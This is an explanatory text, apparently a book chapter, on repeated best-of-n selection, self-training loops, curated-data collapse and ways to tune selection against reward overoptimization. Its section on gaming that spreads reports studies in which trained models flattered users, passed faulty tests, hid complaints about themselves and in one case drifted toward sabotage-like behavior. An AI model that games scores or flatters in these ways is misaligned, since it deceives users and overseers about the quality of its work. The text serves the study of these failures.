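Better training methods come closer to the rule. Sessa and colleagues ran their distillation method repeatedly with n = 2 and n = 4, each time training the model to match best-of-n from a slowly updated copy of itself. *Faster WIND* (2024), a paper on speeding up such loops, describes this update as a moving average. They also trained directly toward best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. Those runs stopped gaining reward, the one with the smallest n first, while the repeated runs kept gaining and got essentially the same reward for a given KL divergence. The experiment shows that small rounds compound, but it measured the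 reward model's score, so it could not show whether true quality rose with it.

Inexact fitting also weakens the limits on rare outputs. Under exact fitting, five rounds of best-of-4 can make a reply at most 1,024 times as likely and never produce a reply that the clone would not write. A fine-tuned network makes small errors, so it gives some probability to replies outside the selected set. The next round scores those replies too and trains the network on any that the scorer overrates.

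Fitting errors can also be useful. If every round of ReST-EM had fit its target exactly, the second and third rounds could not have improved performance on the training problems. The gains on new problems depend on the network applying what it learned on one problem to others.

The loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++ is probably also the main reason these loops stall. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *B-STaR* that earlier self-training loops stopped improving after three to five rounds. They ran nine rounds on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 32 solutions to each problem. The number of different equations among the correct solutions, their measure of variety, fell sharply. The chance that at least one of many draws was correct rose at first, then fell back close to that of a model trained only on human solutions.

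Adding a second score, from a model that rates each step of a solution, preserved much more of the variety, even though a stricter filter usually narrows the data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering by answers alone favors a uniform way of reasoning, while adding step scores keeps good solutions of different kinds. Their method adjusts the sampling temperature and the score threshold before every round, and its accuracy kept rising where other loops leveled off.

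### Loops with a proof checker

Formal mathematics is most like the board games. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a builder can run many rounds with almost no risk of accepting a false proof.

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop to shorten proofs, because automatic provers often write correct proofs that are thousands of lines long. The loop started with 145,000 proofs and a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and the researchers used Lean to find the shortest correct one. The model trained on that version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original, and the shortened proofs became the starting point for the next round. The table gives the average percentage reduction in length on proofs from two standard sets of competition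 problems, of which PutnamBench is the harder.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| One round | 33.4 | 67.0 | 5.2 | 22.5 |
| Two rounds | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

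On miniF2F, the first round improved single attempts by 16 points and the third by 4. Reinforcement learning made single attempts much better, but on PutnamBench it made the best of 32 attempts worse than after two rounds of the loop alone, because the attempts had become too similar. So for the best final result, Gu and colleagues used the model from the third round and repeated the selection at run time. They sampled 64 shorter versions of each proof, kept the shortest correct one and repeated the process from it. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 samples, the average miniF2F proof had shrunk from 334 tokens to 75, and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811.

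One reason for shortening the proofs was to make them easier to read. Lean checks that the shortened proofs are correct but not that they are more readable, and length is a proxy for readability. More than a quarter of the shortened proofs also ran at least 1.5 times faster.

A second system, BFS-Prover-V2, writes proofs one step at a time. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained it in a loop where a language model proposes steps, a tree search explores them and Lean checks each one. Every round runs about ten million searches over some three million problems, and the model trains on the steps that led to finished proofs. They report that training on all these steps soon stops helping and makes the model's output less varied.

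Their first remedy filters the steps by the probability the model assigns them. They drop the most probable steps because these teach the model nothing new. They also drop the least probable ones, which in the cases they examined were mostly needlessly complicated commands. Keeping only the middle range limits how much one round can change the model, but it might also discard the occasional step that is both surprising and good.

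The second remedy is a periodic restart. When progress stalls, the current model solves all past problems again and usually finds shorter proofs. The researchers filter these proofs much more strictly and use them to train a fresh copy of a general pretrained model. The new model does worse than its predecessor at first but overtakes it after returning to the loop. ReST-EM starts from the pretrained model in every round, and the success of both methods suggests that much of what a model picks up in a long loop is habit that can be safely discarded. The finished system proved 95.1% of the miniF2F test problems and 41.4% of those in ProofNet, another benchmark. These figures also reflect a separate planning model that splits hard theorems into parts, so they don't measure the training loop alone.

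Without an outside checker, a loop can go wrong even in a small experiment. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), a model invented tasks that it judged itself able or unable to do, then judged each task eight more times. Its reward was the share of those eight judgments that agreed with the majority. The models drifted toward tasks that were too simple or too complicated, on which their judgments easily agreed, so Kale and Dhami discarded near-duplicates, odd text and tasks with telltale words such as "video". With these filters, the consistency of a Llama model's judgments rose from 33.6% to 43.0% over 30 rounds, with no gain after the 25th. The model also learned something besides agreeing with itself, since its score on an outside test of which questions have an answer rose from 56.1 to 63.1.

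### Gaming that spreads to other tasks

In the examples so far, a flawed score hurts performance on the task it scores. In 2024, researchers tested whether the damage spreads to tasks outside the loop. They built eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which the highest-scoring answer was dishonest or unhelpful. In one set, a person asked about an event they had missed, and the model earned a point for confirming their mistaken belief.

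The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on four of the sets. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 questions, each preceded by reasoning hidden from the scorer. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each question. On the other four sets, which never appeared in training, the model gamed the score 2.6 times as often as before training.

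The increase ranged from one to 19 percentage points. It was largest in a test where the model chose between a sound program and a program that only passed the given test cases, one of which was wrong. It was smallest in a test where the model sorted email and could hide a complaint about itself. A second model compared the private reasoning before and after training. It found that the trained model thought more often about what its conversation partner believed and how its answer would be judged, which would help it game almost any task.

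KL divergence on the training questions is a poor measure of this danger. The score was pass/fail, so if the model had already given the gaming answer 30% of the time, perfect training could have moved it at most ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, on those questions. The n-fold cap applies only to the prompts used for selection and doesn't limit what the model does on other prompts.

Later experiments found the same kind of spread with reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n.

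- In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.
- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to game a small arithmetic testbed also gamed the programming problems of HumanEval. They did so less often on harder LeetCode problems, probably because cheating is harder to carry out there.
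- *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in a developer's production training setup, where gaming learned on coding tasks went along with cooperation with malicious goals and behavior resembling sabotage.

The first result comes from a model deliberately trained to find exploits, so it shows how far gaming can spread but not how far it usually does. None of the three repeats the 2024 design, but together they make its main finding much more credible.

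Prior training in good behavior may not prevent the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models that had gone through character training, which teaches a model to follow certain rules or values, and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks that were open to cheating. The models still cheated when given new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only cheating could pass them.

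### Where repeated curation ends

People also run such loops unintentionally. Many image generators show four pictures per request, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in the training data for later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when every new model trains only on its predecessor's chosen outputs.

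In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward for that user. One round multiplies the probability of any output by less than K, much as best-of-n multiplies it by at most n. If r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach, then

next average of e^r ≥ current average of e^r + (K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^(r*).

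The average therefore rises until all outputs have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to producing only the first model's highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions. This holds even if the first model gave those outputs a tiny probability, as long as it wasn't zero. If customers like a ruinous reply best, the shop's clone would end up giving only that reply, even if its probability started at one in a million.

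For large K, one round is an exponential tilt of strength 1, and t rounds give a tilt of strength t. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t has the same solution as t rounds, so each additional round of filtering and imitation corresponds to a weaker penalty.

The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. They also tried rewarding the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward isn't designed to favor any class, but the generated pictures still became more and more unevenly spread across the classes.

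Mixing original data into every round limits the drift. Suppose a share s of each training set consists of chosen outputs and the rest comes from the original distribution. If m is the largest factor by which any output has become more likely so far, the next round can raise it to at most (1 − s) + sKm. When s is below 1/K, repeating this forever never takes the factor above

(1 − s)/(1 − sK),

and the logarithm of this number is the KL bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove. With K = 4 and 20% chosen outputs, no output ever becomes more than four times as likely, however many rounds follow. The same reasoning covers best-of-n. If the shop makes best-of-16 replies 5% of each training set and fills the rest with its agents' transcripts, the limit is 4.75. If they make up more than a sixteenth, the argument gives no limit at all.

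### When the choosers disagree or change

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a group of malicious users, perhaps hired by a competitor, who choose outputs by a different reward from genuine users. If the two rewards are positively correlated over the model's outputs, the genuine users' average reward still rises. If they are negatively correlated, that rise is no longer guaranteed, and Wei and Zhang conclude that mixing in real data is not a sufficient defense. Because their result is a lower bound, a negative correlation means harm is possible but not certain.

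The share of malicious customers matters too. Suppose the shop's replies are either honest or flattering. Genuine customers give honest replies a reward of 1 and flattering ones 0, and malicious customers do the reverse. With many replies to choose from, the share of honest replies after many rounds follows from Wei and Zhang's formula for one round. If less than 27% of the customers are malicious, all replies eventually become honest. If a third are malicious, the share of honest replies settles at 86%, and if half are, it settles at 50%. If more than 73% are malicious, all replies eventually become flattering.

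The calculation would be the same if the second group were ordinary customers who like flattery. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that, under certain conditions, choosing by several rewards lets a model keep a stable mixture without any real data. The mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a game-theory rule that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, find both stable and unstable cases when preferences differ and real data is included. Disagreement among users can thus protect variety, including whatever a hostile group wants.

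People's preferences may also change as they get used to what a model produces. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' tastes move a little toward the model's average output after every round. If the model trains only on chosen outputs, it can end up producing a single output that is also the only one users want. Any output can take over in this way, depending on the starting point. The proof covers only starting points where one output already makes up more than three-quarters of what the model produces, but a much smaller advantage was enough in the experiments. When users initially preferred airplanes, the airplane share of generated pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over in the same way when users initially preferred cats.

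These runs are better evidence about fixed tastes than changing ones, because users moved 1% of the way toward the model's output per round. After 20 rounds, about 82% of the original preference remained.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data in each round, the loop reaches the same end state from any start. The proof requires chosen outputs to make up less than a sixth of the training data even when users choose almost at random, and less than about one part in ten billion when users choose as sharply as in the experiments. Yet in experiments with 10% chosen pictures and 90% reference pictures, far above that limit, all ten classes stayed close to equal over 20 rounds, whether users started out preferring airplanes or cats.

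Weighting reference pictures toward the classes at risk can protect those classes at lower cost than using equal shares. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes that were expensive to collect to keep at least 8% of the output. When an evenly mixed reference set made up half of the data, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. A weighted set kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the data, at about 7% higher cost. Raising the evenly mixed set to 80% of the data also worked, but it cost about 50% more than the weighted set.

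## Setting the amount of selection

The furniture shop now uses one satisfaction model in several places, each with its own setting (a keep fraction, a number of draws or a number of training rounds). These settings depend on one another because they all push replies toward the same score, so the shop has to choose a total amount of selection. It can rate replies at several amounts and stop increasing selection before the ratings fall.

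### Adding up the stages

Suppose the shop fine-tuned its clone on best-of-4 replies, repeated this with the improved model, and now sends customers the best of 16. If each fine-tuning fits its data exactly, the numbers of draws multiply, and customers get the best of 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 replies from the original clone. Filtering on the same score adds the filter's KL divergence to that of best-of-n. Cloning only the top tenth of replies and then taking the best of 16 moves the replies 2.30 + 1.84 = 4.14 nats from the unfiltered clone, about as far as best-of-170.

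These totals are only a guide, since models fit their training data imperfectly and a filter on whole transcripts selects partly for what the customers said. Two scorers trained on the same ratings should count as one, because they probably overrate the same replies. The count can also start too low if the shop rents its model, since the vendor may already have trained it against a similar reward model.

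### Rating the winners

Next the shop returns to the clone as it was before any selection. It takes customer messages that were not used to train the satisfaction model, draws replies to each, and picks the reply the model scores highest. Experienced agents, who can see the customer's order but not the score, rate the chosen replies from 1 to 10. The results below are invented. Each row uses 200 different messages, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.

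| Draws n | Average score (standard deviations above the clone) | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 6.5 |

The standard error is 2/√200, or 0.14, for each average rating and 0.20 for the difference between two rows. The average rating is highest at 64 draws, but its lead over 16 draws is only 0.1, or half a standard error. Even if the averages in the table were exactly right, a repeat of the study would put 16 above 64 about 31% of the time. The shop would need about 6,300 ratings per row for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. The drop of 0.4 from 64 to 256 draws is two standard errors, so it is probably real.

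Using the same 200 messages in every row would make comparisons between rows more precise, because some messages are harder to answer well than others. If half of the variance in ratings came from the messages, the standard error of a difference would fall from 0.20 to 0.14.

### Finding the turning point

A fitted curve combines the evidence from all the rows. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n in 2022 puts the peak in this example at about 27 draws, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 95. Even that range assumes that the formula has the right shape for the shop's scorer.

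HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the peak without assuming a formula for quality. Its calibration data are pairs of scores, each giving one reply's proxy score and its true quality. The method converts the proxy scores to quantiles u and finds the n at which a little more selection would leave average quality unchanged. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫ quality(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

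with u running from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is the 94th percentile for n = 16. Drawing a little more therefore moves probability to replies above that percentile from replies below it, and the best n is where the gain and the loss cancel. The shop should spend most of its ratings near the top of the ranking, since 81% of best-of-16 winners come from the top tenth.

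Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model instead of human raters. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. HedgeTune found settings at or near the peak when quality rose and then fell as selection increased. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection. But the gold model had scored 12,600 responses to every prompt, far more than people could rate. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or an expensive reward model as the judge, but the calibration would then be only as good as that judge. The search also relies on their single-turning-point theorem, which has exceptions, so the shop should plot the whole curve as well.

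### Stopping short

A common rule in statistics is to choose the mildest setting whose result lies within one standard error of the best. In the example the threshold is 6.9 − 0.14 = 6.76, so the shop would stop at 16 draws. The row with the highest average is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so the rule also guards against a winner's curse in the choice of n. On the fitted curve, 16 draws still give 99% of the peak gain, and 8 draws give 92%.

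The limit applies to all stages combined. If the limit is 16 and the shop fine-tunes on best-of-4 replies, it has four draws left at run time.

Jeremy Gillen's forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes limiting optimization according to how far the proxy can be trusted. With milder selection, a proxy can have more faults and still be good enough. If the satisfaction model is wrong only about the top 0.1% of replies, the error can change average quality by at most 0.4% of the quality range with best-of-4, but by up to 26% with best-of-256. The proposal is hard to apply because the shop has to know how far to trust the scores of its highest-scoring replies, and it has seen few of those.

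Comments on the post raise the concern that teams will be tempted to select a little harder each time. In the example, even a careful team could do this. Suppose the shop doubles n whenever a test finds no significant loss from the last doubling. On the fitted curve, the six doublings from 16 to 1,024 draws lose 0.33 rating points, a third of the gain. No single doubling loses more than about 0.10, and a test with 200 ratings per setting would detect a loss of that size only about 7% of the time. Meanwhile the proxy score rises at every step.

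Comparing each new setting with the original 16 draws would be safer, though 200 ratings per setting would detect the full loss only 37% of the time, compared with 81% for 600 ratings. The shop could also set a maximum number of draws in advance and raise it only when ratings show an improvement, since a test that finds no harm may be too small to detect it.

### Drawing more without selecting harder

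In best-of-n, n sets both the number of replies and how strongly the method selects among them. Soft best-of-n separates the two by picking a reply with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's score and λ is a temperature. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high λ gives a random pick.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, λ is 0.5 and n is 16, soft best-of-n can make a reply at most 5.3 times as likely, compared with 16 times under best-of-16. This cap never exceeds e², or about 7.4, however many replies the shop draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that at these settings the result is within 0.1 nats of the exponential tilt. But the selection is mild, slightly weaker than best-of-2 if the scores are quantiles. The cap also disappears if scores have no upper limit, so the shop should convert them to quantiles first.

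Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on a one-billion-parameter language model, with another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the fall. Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit in an artificial case, taking 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversing the relationship between proxy and true score for the top 5%. From about 50 draws upward, soft best-of-n at the best temperature had an average true reward 10% higher than best-of-n. They chose that temperature using the true scores, so a builder with a few hundred ratings should expect a smaller gain.

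Their other proposal, Best-of-Poisson, draws one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra replies with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. The builder can therefore adjust the amount of selection continuously with a single setting, μ. When scores are quantiles, the result has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats above that of the exponential tilt with the same average score. The practical gain is small, because ordinary best-of-n is never more than about 0.02 nats above the tilt. The method also doesn't protect against an overrated top reply. With 16 draws on average, it makes that reply 16 times as likely, as best-of-16 does.

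### When more draws stop helping

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy. The first part of the bound comes from the scorer's errors. Best-of-n makes any reply at most n times as likely, so if the scorer's average squared error on ordinary replies is ε², its average squared error on the winners is at most nε², and the typical error grows no faster than ε√n. The second part is the risk that the draws contain no good reply, which depends on coverage, or how much probability the base model gives to the replies the better policy would choose.

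Suppose one reply in 20 is good, quality runs from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.02. Leaving out constants, the bound on the shortfall is

e^(−n/20) + 0.02√n,

which is 0.53 for 16 draws, 0.20 for 64 and 0.32 for 256. Few draws miss the good replies, and many draws find replies that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ε√C, where C is the coverage coefficient, here 20. That is 0.02 in this example.

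When the better policy favors some replies by enormous factors, best-of-n does worse than the best this limit allows. The guaranteed bound on its shortfall then shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, so cutting the scorer's error by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of only 100.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. The solution multiplies a reply's probability by (r − λ)/β if its score r is above a cutoff λ, and by zero otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the factor rises linearly from there to 10 at the top score. Like a quantilizer, this rule limits how much more likely any reply can become, and extra draws only bring the sampler closer to the target distribution. The algorithm estimates λ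 from a batch of draws, then goes through draws one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor.

Huang and colleagues compared the new method with best-of-8,192 on grade-school math, harder math, and college math and chemistry questions. On grade-school math with the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. The new method had the higher average in eight of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also tuned β but left n fixed, which favors the new method.

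Later papers are less favourable to the χ² method, although Adam Block is an author of all of them. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) note that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the χ² method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They measure success by the true win rate against the base model, and the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary replies wrongly. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well tuned and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse.

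The number of draws, n, still needs tuning. Selection makes any reply at most n times as likely, so a scorer that misorders 1% of ordinary pairs can misorder at most 16% of comparisons between a best-of-16 winner and a fresh reply. The winner outscores the fresh reply 94% of the time, so it is truly better at least 78% of the time. With 64 draws, the same calculation guarantees only 34%. Sriraman and Block therefore add their own penalty and prove that, with it, performance does not decay as n grows.

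### Lowering scores that deserve less trust

Instead of weakening selection for every reply, a builder can lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. An older way to do this is an ensemble, meaning several reward models that differ in their random starting point. If k models make errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

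σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five models cuts the variance to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring the variance below 50%.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested alternatives to simply averaging the members' scores. One rule used the lowest score that any member gave, and another subtracted a penalty when the members disagreed. In a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, these rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%, including when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

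Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and worked best when their members had differed since the start of pretraining. But some exploits remained because every member made the same kind of mistake. If all five of the shop's models learned from the same star ratings, all five may give the ruinous offer a high score.

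*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces a method called caution that needs only one reward model. It trains a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary replies from the base model. The network usually predicts poorly on replies unlike its training data, so its squared error serves as a measure of how unusual a reply is. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and selects the reply with the highest result. The method needs sample prompts but no human ratings.

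They tested it on a language model with three billion parameters, using up to 512 draws. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives percent accuracy on separate GSM8K problems and on two harder sets, at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
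|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, selecting more cautiously raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and cut the later fall from 7.7 points to 1.5. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with n, but its figures still show the 1.5-point fall. On the other tasks, ignoring the reward model and selecting the most familiar answer gave the best results, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide on those tasks to begin with.

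Accuracy at 512 draws was only 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the total weight, but 80% to 81% when it had 60% to 80%. A more accurate predictor did not help, because it also predicted unusual replies well and so stopped flagging them.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and a cautionary penalty moved it to 996th place. The shop might want such a penalty to guard against a ruinous offer, but it would also lower the score of an agent's rare warning that a chair is unsafe.

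### Reading the winners

Whichever rule the shop uses, someone should read the selected replies mixed with unselected replies to the same messages. They should look for features that have become common, such as promises, flattery or sheer length, and for useful ones that have disappeared.

They should also read winners from stronger selection than the shop plans to use. Suppose the clone produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 draws and the satisfaction model always ranks it first. Best-of-16 would send it about once in 6,250 messages, so a sample of 200 winners would have only a 3% chance of including one. With best-of-256, the chance would be 40%.

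### What the ratings miss

Even with a 40% chance of being caught, such a reply will probably be missed. At 10,000 messages a day, best-of-16 would send it to one or two customers daily, and the ratings would barely change. Finding no examples of a harm in 200 replies rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%. For rarer harms, the shop needs protection that doesn't depend on having seen them, such as a refund limit that no reply can override.

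Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the raters share the proxy's mistakes. If the agents who rate the winning replies like flattery as much as the customers do, their ratings will keep rising with n after honest service has started to decline. The math tests above avoid this because their answers can be checked, but Aminian and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues used models as judges. The shop can check a few things that don't depend on anyone's taste, such as whether the customer had to write again about the same problem and what the reply cost. If those get worse while the ratings improve, the shop should reduce n.
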